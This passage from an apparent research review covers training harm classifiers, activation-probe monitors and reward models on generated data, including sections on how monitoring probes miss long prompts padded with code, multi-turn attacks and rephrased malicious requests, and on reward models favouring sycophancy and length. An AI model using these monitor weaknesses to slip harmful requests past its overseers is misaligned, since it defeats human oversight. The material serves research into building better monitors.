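| *SynBullying*, Grok (F1) | 100% | 68.2 | 50.5 | 67.7 | 46.5 |
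| *SynBullying*, GPT-4o (F1) | 100% | 68.2 | 49.0 | 65.8 | 46.5 |
| *YouthSafe* (F1) | 27% | 76 | 85 | 88 | 78 |
| *Fence*, prompt injection (macro F1) | 100% | – | – | 92 | 45 |
| *Fence*, off-topic (macro F1) | 100% | – | – | 66 | 44 |

Generated data looks most useful in *YouthSafe*, where most of the test data is also generated. But *Fence* shows that a classifier can learn to recognise real attacks from generated examples when real harmless queries are also available.

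### Other comparisons of human and generated text

Large losses in accuracy also occur outside harm detection. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) trained the same small model on human-written reviews and on equal numbers of generated ones, then tested it on rating real film reviews on a five-level scale from very negative to very positive. Its accuracy was 58.1% after training on human reviews and between 38.3% and 43.0% after training on reviews from the four generators. The human-trained model's lead does not seem to come from familiarity with the source of the test, because it still led by at least 13 points on reviews from a different site, Yelp.

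The generated reviews were mostly easier to learn than the human ones, which suggests that they contained too few of the unclear cases found in real reviews. Adding human-written examples to the prompt, or asking for ambiguous reviews, had no consistent effect on this. Filtering the data down to the third of examples that the small model most often classified correctly during training raised the score for Qwen's data from 40.8 to 49.0 on an emotion task, but lowered it from 40.4 to 35.5 on the film reviews.

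*Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found a much smaller gap in multilingual classification. With Gemma and Qwen as generators, results from training on human-written and generated data differed by at most 2%, though the gap was larger in the study's main experiments. Lago and colleagues also used Gemma and Qwen models, so the choice of generator alone is unlikely to explain the different results. The task probably matters too, because the boundaries between five levels of sentiment are fine, and a generator may place them differently from the people who labelled the test data.

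Research on toxic text provides more direct evidence that vocabulary matters. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, trained models to rewrite toxic messages politely. Models trained on generated toxic text performed up to 30% worse than those trained on human text. They attribute the loss to generators reusing a small set of insults. They had altered the internal activations of the Llama 3 and Qwen generators, which can suppress refusals. A generator that complies may therefore still write a narrow range of abuse. A detector trained on such text could miss less common insults, although rewriting is a different task from detection.

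When real data is scarce, generated text may still be the better option. *ToxiGAN* (2026), which uses a language model to guide a smaller generator towards toxic content, reports that its samples can then help a classifier as much as real annotated text. *SynBullying* shows that generated text doesn't always help in such cases, since it had only about 2,200 authentic messages and gained almost nothing from generated ones. Its generated chats covered the same four scenarios as the authentic ones, whereas those in *YouthSafe* added risks that the real chats lacked.

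### Choosing a generator

*MisSynth* (2025) changed only the generator while training the same model to recognise fallacies in arguments about science. The macro F1 score was 62.1 with data from OpenAI's o3, 65.3 with GPT-4.1, 69.0 with o4-mini and 70.5 with GPT-5. The smaller o4-mini therefore produced better training data than o3. *MisSynth* reports one score per generator, so some of the spread may be chance.

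*RoSE* (2025) notes that no established benchmark exists for choosing a generator of training data for classifiers. Developers usually compare candidates on a human-labelled test set, which may be too expensive or may not exist. Measuring the generated text is cheaper but can be misleading. In *SynBullying*, GPT-4o's chats had the most varied vocabulary and the mix of abuse types closest to the teenagers', yet they produced the least accurate classifier.

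## Activation probes trained on generated conversations

An activation probe can learn from tens or hundreds of labelled conversations, so it is practical for developers to generate a separate training set for each behaviour they want to monitor. Real examples can be very scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, consider a developer with thousands of records of a model behaving well and only a few verified cases of it misbehaving.

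For *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) needed records of AI agents helping with cyberattacks. They had one language model repeatedly try to talk an agent into misusing its tools, and added data from vendors and from deployment. The agent may refuse, so a harmful goal doesn't always produce a harmful record. A judge model therefore labelled each passage separately, which gave them over a million labelled passages.

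Generated data is also usually off-policy, meaning that a model other than the monitored one wrote the replies. This is a bigger problem for probes than for text classifiers, because a probe is then trained on the activations of a model reading another model's reply but is often used on a model writing its own. A model's internal state when it reads another model's lie may differ from its state when it is lying.

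Kirch, Dower and colleagues studied this problem in *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (2026). According to Checkervarty's summary, they found that the method of generating data mattered much more for some behaviours than for others, and most for those that depend on the intent behind a reply rather than its surface form. They also concluded that closing the gap between two domains may require much more diverse training data.

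### Learning curves for three concepts

Checkervarty measured how much generated data a probe needs for three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. The main probe reads layer 32 of Gemma 3 27B. The tests contain 6,462 conversations from 14 distributions, four for each of the first two concepts and six for instruction following. Each of those six covers a different failure, such as refusing a harmless question, contradicting a supplied document or answering the previous question again. The good and bad replies follow the same user messages, so the topic doesn't reveal the label.

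Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Nemotron 3 Ultra 550B generated the training data. For each concept, each model wrote 600 conversations from a general prompt, which contained a definition and one example, and 600 from a detailed prompt, which also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. Checkervarty trained probes on between 10 and 590 of these conversations, usually with eight random draws at each size.

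For comparison, Checkervarty trained the same kind of probe on part of each test distribution and tested it on the rest. The mean AUROC was about 0.98 for all three concepts, so a probe of this design can score high on these concepts. This data is "real" in the sense that it comes from the same sources as the tests, but one source, ToolACE, is synthetic, and some of the replies are templated refusals or a language model's rewrites.

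With 590 conversations from the general prompt, instruction-following probes reached a mean AUROC of only 0.71. To see how quickly each probe learned, Checkervarty fitted a curve to its scores:

$$A(n)=L+\frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}$$

Here $A(n)$ is the AUROC after $n$ samples, $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level the curve approaches and $k$ is its steepness. When $n=m$, the fraction equals half of $U-L$, so $m$ samples provide half of the total gain. Checkervarty calls $m$ the half-gain size. Its median was 22 for both high-stakes situations and harmful replies, and 164 for instruction following.

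Cutting the training set from 590 detailed-prompt conversations to 80 lowered AUROC by at most 0.02 for high-stakes probes, at most 0.06 for harmful-reply probes, and between 0.08 and 0.21 for instruction-following probes. The half-gain sizes for individual curves are much less certain than the medians. For a third of the curves, the 95% interval spans more than a factor of ten.

### The coverage test

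Instruction following might need more data simply because its tests include six kinds of conversation instead of four. Checkervarty's coverage test checks this by measuring how well one kind of conversation substitutes for another.

Take doctor–patient dialogues, one of the four high-stakes kinds. A tagger model first sorts the generated conversations by kind. Checkervarty then trains probes on three versions of the set: the doctor–patient dialogues alone, the whole set, and the whole set without those dialogues. Testing all three on the actual doctor–patient dialogues gives three learning curves, which two ratios compare:

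$$R=\frac{m_{\text{whole set}}}{m_{\text{own kind}}}\qquad G=\frac{\text{AUROC gain without own kind}}{\text{AUROC gain from whole set}}$$

$R$ is the number of samples from the mixed set needed to match one sample of the right kind. If the other kinds are perfect substitutes, $R$ is 1. If they are useless, only one sample in six helps an instruction-following probe, and $R$ is about 6. $G$ is the share of the improvement that remains when the right kind is missing. The table gives medians, first for the generated data, then for the real data.

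| Concept | Half-gain size, own kind | Half-gain size, whole set | $R$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 7 / 12 | 8 / 16 | 1.2 / 1.5 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Harmful replies | 7 / 9 | 18 / 20 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 0.90 / 0.76 |
| Instruction following | 11 / 17 | 117 / 75 | 5.3 / 4.7 | 0.67 / 0.51 |

A probe learns about equally fast for every concept when it is trained on samples of the right kind, but the concepts differ in how much samples of other kinds contribute. Checkervarty estimates that this difference accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction following and the other two concepts on generated data, and 66% on real data. The concepts fall in the same order on real data, so the generators' habits can't be the main cause of the gap.

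The result depends on how Checkervarty defined the concepts. An unjustified refusal and an exaggerated summary are both failures to follow instructions, but a probe trained to detect one is unlikely to detect the other. On real data, a probe trained on refusals performed close to chance on the other five kinds of failure. A developer could treat these failures as six separate targets, each of which needs few samples. The ordering is also based on only three concepts.

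For developers without real data, Checkervarty suggests measuring $T$, the AUROC of a probe trained on one generated kind and tested on the other generated kinds. If $K$ is the number of kinds, a rough estimate of $R$ is

$$\hat{R}=1+2(K-1)(1-T)$$

For instruction following, $T$ is 0.80 on generated data, so the estimate is $1+2\times5\times0.20=3.0$, but the measured median across the test distributions is 6.3. On real data, $T$ is 0.59, and the estimate of 5.1 is close to the measured 4.7.

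The estimate from generated data is too low because probes transfer more easily between generated kinds of conversation than between real ones. High-stakes probes trained on one generated kind scored 0.98 on the other generated kinds but only 0.80 on the corresponding tests. Probes trained on one real kind scored 0.87 on both. Perhaps a generator marks the difference between high and low stakes in much the same way in every setting. A developer who checks coverage only with generated conversations will probably overestimate it.

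### How much the choice of generator matters

Across 383 learning curves, the test distribution explained 42% to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of half-gain size, and most of that came from the concept. The generator explained only 3% to 5%, which counts against the worry that a generator's quirks largely determine how much data a probe needs.

But the analysis compares four language models with one another, so it can't detect the effect of a habit they all share. Although the generator's average effect was small, it explained 22% to 25% of the variance for one concept, instruction following, which is about as much as the test distribution did.

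Generators can differ in the quality of the probes they produce even when they have only a small effect on the amount of data. With 590 detailed-prompt conversations, instruction-following probes scored 0.93 with DeepSeek's data and 0.71 with Nemotron's. With 80 conversations, Llama's data was best at 0.80, and DeepSeek's gave 0.72. Llama's data also produced the best high-stakes probe and the worst harmful-reply probe at the largest size. When rankings reverse like this, a generator's average effect can be close to zero even though the choice of generator matters a great deal for each concept.

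Combining generators also had mixed results. With general prompts, adding the full datasets from more generators raised the high-stakes score from 0.88 to 0.93 but hardly changed the instruction-following score. Some of the high-stakes gain may come from the extra data rather than the variety of generators.

Checkervarty also removed the conversations whose labels were easiest to guess from their words. Averaged over 43 datasets, this changed AUROC by only −0.0001. However, those datasets came from an adversarial process that paired each new example with a slightly edited one of the opposite label, so single words revealed less about the label than they might in an ordinary generated set.

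### The level reached with real and generated samples

The next table shows mean AUROC on the tests. The columns for generated data average the four generators.

| Concept | General prompt, 590 samples | Detailed prompt, 80 | Detailed prompt, 590 | Real, 80 | Real, largest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 (590 samples) |
| Harmful replies | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.95 (170) |
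| Instruction following | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.97 (300) |

Probes for high-stakes situations did slightly better when trained on 80 generated conversations than on 80 real ones, but real data did better in larger sets. For instruction following, describing the missing kinds of conversation in the prompt closed about half of the gap between 0.71 and 0.97.

The other half must have a different cause, since the detailed prompt already listed every kind of conversation. When Checkervarty trained probes only on the right kind, the fitted level for real samples was between 0.99 and 1.00 on every test. For generated samples, the median fitted level was 0.84 for instruction following, 0.95 for high-stakes situations and 0.96 for harmful replies. Checkervarty attributes this gap to how the generators write each kind of conversation, and adding more samples of the same kind does not close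 it.

That could mean style, but also bad replies that are too obviously bad. Some of the real data's advantage must also come from exposure to the source, since a probe trained on a source's templated refusals, for example, can learn the template.

Better instructions can reduce the gap. For six of the test distributions, Claude Opus 5 read the files and wrote five prompts, which DeepSeek then used. Scores differed by as much as 0.23 on one distribution. Prompts that stayed close to their distribution had almost the same half-gain size. Few developers have test data to copy in this way. Checkervarty also used a separate set of real data to decide when to stop training even the ordinary generated-data probes.

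### High-stakes probes outside their training data

McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes probes had a mean AUROC above 0.99 on new conversations from the process that generated their training data, but about 0.916 on six outside datasets. Alfano and colleagues report that their probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while a language model reading the text caught 72.7%, at thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless records. Their red-teaming system generated both the training and test records, so the probe's detection rate may also be lower on records from elsewhere.

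Wording caused some of the errors made by McKenzie and colleagues' probe. The word-count classifier that they used to filter their training data predicted its labels with 88.9% accuracy, so vocabulary was a strong clue to the label. The probe classified a message about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but classified it as low-stakes when they removed the word "emergency". The probe had learned more than vocabulary, though, since on the outside datasets it far outperformed a classifier based on word statistics.

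Other errors came from kinds of conversation that the training set lacked. The probe raised false alarms on very short social media posts with no context. It also missed high-stakes tool use, such as a routine request for a stock price when a trading company relies on the answer. Adding as few as 32 examples from the same sources as the tests improved the probes. With 256 such examples, the generated data still helped.

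Similarity in vocabulary between a dataset and the generated training data did not reliably predict the probe's performance. Of the six outside datasets, Aya Redteaming had the word frequencies closest to those of the training data, and the probe's AUROC on it was 0.90. The AUROC was higher, at 0.95, on Anthropic's collection of chatbot conversations, whose word frequencies differed from the training data's about twice as much.

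### Missing lengths and formats in Gemini's probes

Coverage gaps also occur when most of the data is not generated. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. Most of their 3,175 training examples were attack prompts curated by security experts or harmless prompts, some from real user traffic. Only 41 were generated multi-turn attacks, and none of the examples were very long.

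The long test prompts combined a harmful request with large amounts of code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the tokens missed 99% of these attacks, because a short request barely changes the average of a very long text. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, missed 88%. Training it on long prompts reduced this to 1.3% but took 22 times as much compute. A probe that scored ten-token windows and used the highest score missed only 3% without training on any long prompts, so a better design can sometimes make up for missing data.

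The ten-token probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was prompted rather than specially trained, each missed 8.6% of short attacks. On multi-turn attacks, the probe missed 26% and Gemini 14%, though Gemini raised more false alarms than the probe on harmless multi-turn chats. One linear probe missed only 5% of the multi-turn attacks but flagged 75% of those harmless chats. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and diverse training data.

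### When style matters more than coverage

Stylistic differences mislead probes most when the examples for each label come from a different source. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on malicious prompts from one public dataset and harmless prompts from another. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but the probes detected only 0% to 30.5% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, a benchmark not used in training. These figures use a fixed threshold, so some of the drop may come from a shift in scores rather than a failure to rank malicious prompts above harmless ones.

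A second experiment shows more directly that the probes relied on phrasing. GPT-4o made malicious prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes recognised only 8% to 37% of the new prompts as harmless. On the two benchmarks where GPT-4o also paraphrased the harmless versions to change their structure, accuracy rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. The experiment used benchmark prompts rather than generated dialogues, but a developer who generates only the harmful half of a dataset creates the same kind of shortcut.

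Tyagi and Heimersheim tested a similar setup with spam detection. They started with one to ten real spam emails and many real harmless ones, and had GPT-4o-mini write more spam. Doubling the amount of spam this way helped about as much as doubling the number of real examples, and raised the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate by about 10 percentage points. Probes trained on ten or twenty times the original amount of spam did worse than those trained on double. Tyagi and Heimersheim suspect that the probes started learning the generator's style. Some of the generated emails were also very similar, and this lack of variety may have contributed.

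Adding more kinds of harmful conversation would not fix such a dataset, because every new example would still pair the generator's style with the harmful label. Once examples with both labels come from the same sources and style no longer separates them, missing kinds of conversation become the larger risk for a concept like instruction following, where training on one kind helps the probe little on another. Missing kinds matter much less for detecting high-stakes situations, because a probe keeps most of its accuracy on kinds that were not in its training data.

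## Reward models that favour familiar styles

A reward model can learn to favour any habit that is more common in winning responses than in losing ones, even if the habit adds nothing to the answer. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested for five habits of language models: length, structure (such as numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many general claims instead of a few specific ones).

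### Pairs that differ in one feature

Ordinary responses differ in many ways. A longer answer may also be more accurate, for example. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore built counterfactual pairs, in which two versions of a response differ mainly in one feature. For jargon, they had GPT-4o rewrite a response with more technical terms, then rewrite the result in plain language. The pair consists of these two rewrites, so any side effects of GPT-4o's rewriting should appear in both.

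Four reward models, all trained on an earlier Skywork collection of 80,000 preference pairs, scored 100 pairs for each feature. Three people also compared the versions in each pair, and the majority choice became the human label.

The reward models preferred the structured version in 89.5% of pairs. People liked structure about as much, and the models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these pairs. The models and people differed more on other features. Reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The models also preferred the vague version in about 61% of pairs, and they disagreed with people in more than half of the vagueness pairs.

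Disagreement on jargon was above 50% too. Suppose that the models had ignored the content and picked the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time. They would then have disagreed with people in

$$0.475\times0.791+0.525\times0.209\approx 49\%$$

of pairs. So their scores contained no useful information about which technical rewrites people would accept.

The human labels are noisy, however. Judging by the published agreement rates, all three people agreed on only about one in six of the length pairs. Three coin flips would match a quarter of the time, though people could also answer "tie", which makes unanimity less likely. The overall preference for shorter versions is too large to be chance, but no reward model could be expected to match the majority on every pair. Agreement was highest for vagueness, where the annotators were three of the researchers.

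### How an imbalance becomes a preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response in a pair was structured as a list, it won 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

A modest imbalance like this can produce a very consistent preference. If a list were the only evidence available, training with the Bradley–Terry loss would give lists a bonus $b$ with $\sigma(b)=0.655$, so

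$$b=\ln\frac{0.655}{0.345}\approx 0.64$$

The two responses in a counterfactual pair differ in little besides format, so a bonus of any size for lists is enough to decide which scores higher. A reward model could therefore prefer lists in nearly every such pair even if they won only two-thirds of the time in its training data. The 89.5% figure measures how consistent the preference is, not how strong. A bonus of 0.64 would not offset a content score that was 2 points lower.

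Imbalances explain the other features less well. Length, vagueness and sycophancy each had about the same correlation with the training labels as with people's choices on the counterfactual pairs. People mostly chose the shorter versions, so it is unclear why models trained on such labels would favour longer ones. Some of the preference may come from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that base models can also pass on values.

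### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

To correct the preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither response had the feature. They had GPT-4o add it to the losing response and left the winner unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. For structure and jargon, these examples included some ordinary pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

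| Feature | Change in preference for the feature | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

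Average disagreement between the reward models and people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. However, agreement clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. The reward models had not favoured structure or sycophancy more than people did, so training against those two features probably overcorrected.

The new training pairs could introduce their own shortcut: GPT-4o rewrote only the losers, so a reward model could learn to mark down GPT-4o's phrasing. This can't explain the results in the table, because both versions in every test pair are GPT-4o rewrites. But it could affect scores in ordinary use. Giving the winners a neutral rewrite would reduce the risk.

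The method also requires someone to think of the features first. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates possible explanations for a reward model's choices, filters them with counterfactual tests and uses those that pass to retrain the model. In one reward model, it found features including prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Retraining improved three reward models on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general ability.

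### Sensitivity to a model's style

A model's style may consist of hundreds of habits that are difficult to name. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measures style as a whole by testing whether a reward model gives higher scores to text that a particular language model predicts unusually well.

For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, they add up the log-probabilities that model $m$ gives to the tokens and divide by the response's length in bytes, $B(y)$:

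$$s_m(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{B(y)}\sum_t \log P_m(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Dividing by bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. Simple text gets a high $s_m$ from every model, so Fein and colleagues subtract the median for a panel of other models:

$$\Delta s_m = s_m-\operatorname{median}_{p\neq m}\, s_p$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose model $m$ gives a 400-byte response a total log-probability of −200, so $s_m$ is −200/400 = −0.50. The nine other models give −0.70, −0.66, −0.63, −0.60, −0.58, −0.57, −0.55, −0.52 and −0.49. Their median is −0.58, so $\Delta s_m$ is +0.08, and the response is more typical of $m$ than of the panel. If the text were simpler and every model's value were 0.2 higher, $\Delta s_m$ would still be +0.08.

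Fein and colleagues calculated this for ten language models and 4,800 responses that 24 models wrote to real WildChat prompts. They computed the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, between $\Delta s_m$ and the scores from each of five reward models. Averaged over the ten language models, the absolute correlation was between 0.08 and 0.12 for every reward model.

Some individual correlations were much larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. A Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2 7B (−0.21), and an older reward model built on DeBERTa gave lower scores to text typical of Gemma 2 9B (−0.23).

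Squaring a correlation gives a rough estimate of the share of variance in reward rankings associated with style. An average correlation of 0.1 corresponds to about 1%, and correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 to 4% to 16%. The largest correlation measured, 0.37, corresponds to about 14%.

These figures may overstate the effect of style. Fein and colleagues found significant correlations with several panels, normalisations and types of average, but none of these checks compared responses of equal quality. If Qwen2.5's style is more common in good answers, a reward model that scored only quality would still show a positive correlation. The DeBERTa reward model makes this explanation more plausible. Its correlation with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is 0.18, but it dates from 2023, before Qwen2.5 existed, so it can't have learned to favour Qwen2.5's style from Qwen2.5's text.

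Combining responses to different prompts may also distort the correlations. Because training only compares responses to the same prompt, a reward model can score every answer to one prompt higher than every answer to another without being penalised. If the high-scoring prompts also tend to get Qwen-like answers, scores will correlate with style even if style never affects the choice between two answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues make a similar criticism of a rival correction for length, which removes the correlation between length and score across all prompts but not within each one.

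Some evidence also suggests that style has little influence when responses clearly differ in content. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the winning and losing responses have similar wording, but only the winners meet a user's stated needs. Reward models' preferences on this benchmark persisted after the responses were paraphrased.

### The preference data as a possible cause

Fein and colleagues suggest that reward models learn to favour the styles of the models that wrote their preference data. Text from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families is common in public preference datasets. They did not isolate this cause by experiment, which would require training the same reward model on data from different generators and comparing the correlations.

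*RewardBench 2* (2025) compared reward models trained on two preference collections, one from Skywork and one made for the Tulu family of language models. The Tulu collection includes responses from a Tulu model, and reward models trained on it ranked Tulu responses higher than those trained on the Skywork collection did. The Tulu collection is also larger (270,000 pairs to Skywork's 80,000) and was labelled differently, so the difference in ranking may not come from style alone.

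A more extreme kind of dataset uses the same two generators throughout and always treats the larger one's response as the winner. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how much a style feature can reveal in such data. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the winners and $p_r$ of the losers, a classifier that sees only this feature can pick the winner with accuracy

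$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

If the larger model uses headings in 70% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, headings alone identify the winner 70% of the time. Adding more pairs from the same generators would not change this. On maths problems, a classifier given only formatting features separated winners from losers with an AUROC of 0.83 for one pair of generators and 1.00 for another.

Curci and colleagues used this data for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A small OLMo 2 model gained an average of 4.8 points across four benchmarks when the pairs came from many generators and a judge model chose the winners, but lost an average of 0.1 points with single-pair data. In a wider set of experiments, models trained on single-pair data told winners from losers about 27 percentage points more accurately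 but improved less on benchmarks, apparently because they had learned an easy distinction that didn't make their answers better.

Style is a likely cause, but Curci and colleagues tested this only indirectly because they considered it impractical to control every style feature in a varied dataset. Instead, they used nine generators without a judge. The average result improved for three of the four trained models but remained well below the result with judge-labelled data. The new dataset also ranked the generators by benchmark scores instead of size, so a larger difference in quality between preferred and rejected responses may have contributed to the improvement.

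Human labels don't necessarily prevent the problem. *Style over Substance* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark in which people chose the better of two model-written descriptions of the emotions in a video. Each pair came from two of seven generators, and a simple word-frequency classifier identified a description's generator with 99.5% accuracy. A predictor given only the descriptions' lengths and the generators' names scored 65.8 at guessing people's choices, while a 7-billion-parameter judge model with access to the video scored 66.8.

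When a person preferred the description from the generator that usually lost, trained judges still chose the usual winner's description 63% to 80% of the time. Some of these cases may be labelling errors, since each pair had only one annotator. A generator that usually wins may also write better descriptions. But a judge can reach the published scores without checking either description against the video.

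### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues also tried to correct finished reward models without retraining them. Their method, null-space projection, removes the part of a model's activations that represents an unwanted feature.

To find the direction that represents length, they recorded the final-layer activations for long and short versions of correct answers. They subtracted the average for the short answers from the average for the long ones and scaled the result to length 1. If $h$ is an activation vector and $p$ is this direction, the projection replaces $h$ with

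$$h' = h-(p\cdot h)\,p$$

If the reward is a linear function of the activations, $r=w\cdot h+c$, the new score is

$$r' = r-(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h)$$

The projection therefore subtracts an amount proportional to how far the response lies along the length direction. This works well if that direction represents little besides length, but if it also represents something useful, the projection removes that too.

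Length was a good candidate for the projection. Fein and colleagues measured how often reward models scored a correct answer to a school maths problem above an incorrect one of about 180 words. The correct answer was either concise (about 170 words) or padded to about 480 words. The table gives this accuracy in percent, before and after the projection.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
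|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model favoured long answers so strongly that it seemed good at maths when the correct answers were long. After the projection, it did no better than guessing. The four newer models, by contrast, chose a wrong answer more often when the correct one was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers curating the training data to remove the preference for length.

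That curation had benefits. RM-Bench tests whether reward models score a correct answer above a wrong one written in a more impressive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists scores on the benchmark's hardest setting of 49.3 for one of the models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, about the same as guessing, and 86.5 for its Skywork successor of the same size. The newer models' scores still rise with length on the responses in *RewardBench 2*, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, so they don't penalise length in general. They may have learned to penalise padding so heavily that the penalty sometimes outweighs correctness.

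The projection also reduced the effect of hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers had lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. After the projection, hedging changed accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. But the projection also weakened a useful preference. On maths questions that the Llama-based Skywork model judged correctly, it had always scored the direct correct answer above the hedged one, but afterwards it did so only 60% of the time.

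Sycophancy was harder to remove because agreeing with a user who is wrong produces much the same activations as agreeing with one who is right. On one set of questions, the larger Qwen-based model sided with a mistaken user 36.5% of the time without the projection and 16.0% with it. But on questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong, the projection also reduced the share where a user's correct suggestion helped, from 57.0% to 16.8%.

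Fein and colleagues say that projection can't correct for model style either. They argue that style has many sources, depends on the prompt and is mixed up with content, so no single direction can represent it. Before projection, a linear classifier could separate their style examples only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.85, compared with up to 1.00 for length. However, removing one direction reduced the AUROC for style to between 0.53 and 0.62, much as it did for hedging. They don't report whether this also reduced the correlation between style and reward, so their claim about style is less well supported than the one about sycophancy.

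### Side effects of a correction

The projections had little effect on general accuracy. Average accuracy on *RewardBench 2* was 70.1% before the length projection and 69.3% after, within the 5-point loss that Fein and colleagues had set as acceptable. But *UNMASK* (2026) found that length and formatting help predict the labels in several sections of that benchmark, and that one kind of apologetic refusal predicted the label without error in the safety section. A reward model that relied on apologies could therefore score well on that section, and removing this reliance might lower its score.

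Fein and colleagues also had reward models choose the best of 64 answers to each maths problem, which is closer to how developers use them. The length projection raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of the gain came from the DeBERTa model, and the average for the four newer models did not change.

Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, using a reward model's score minus a penalty for length. As the penalty increased, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41% and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Neither accuracy nor confidence changed without the penalty. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which leaves more confident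 answers.

The experiment used a simple penalty, so it doesn't show that null-space projection has the same effect. When reward models chose among responses to general prompts, the length projection improved the choices of four of the five models and worsened those of the AllenAI model. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections for biases like these. Some improved the trained model's responses, but none was tested on enough of the model's other habits to rule out that a different bias had grown.

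## Reward models that inherit values from their base model

A reward model starts out as a language model, so some of its preferences may come from pretraining rather than from its preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues separate the two influences by training reward models from different base models on the same data. Without such a comparison, researchers could easily attribute a value bias to the models that wrote or labelled the data when it was already in the base model.

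### Scoring every one-word answer

In exhaustive token search, a reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer to a question. Christian and some of the same colleagues introduced the method in 2025, with questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. Across ten reward models, the base model explained 27% of the variance in the differences between their token rankings.

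The 2026 study quantifies this observation using word lists that psychologists have compiled and validated. Agency words concern individual goals ("success", "skills", "capability"), and communion words concern relationships ("love", "friends", "relationships"). Christian and colleagues wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Ten leading reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, then scored the words as answers.

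When the question was about the best thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed, which rules out the possibility that each group simply scores certain words higher whatever the question. The effect sizes are moderate, with a Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random score from the higher group is higher than a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, with 3.67 and 2.33 on average, compared with 5 and 0 for Gemma-based models.

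A second word list, covering five moral themes, gave less clear results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based ones did for both the best thing and the worst, which looks more like a general preference for those words than approval of authority. Only words about care showed a clear reversal between best and worst, as words about agency and communion had.

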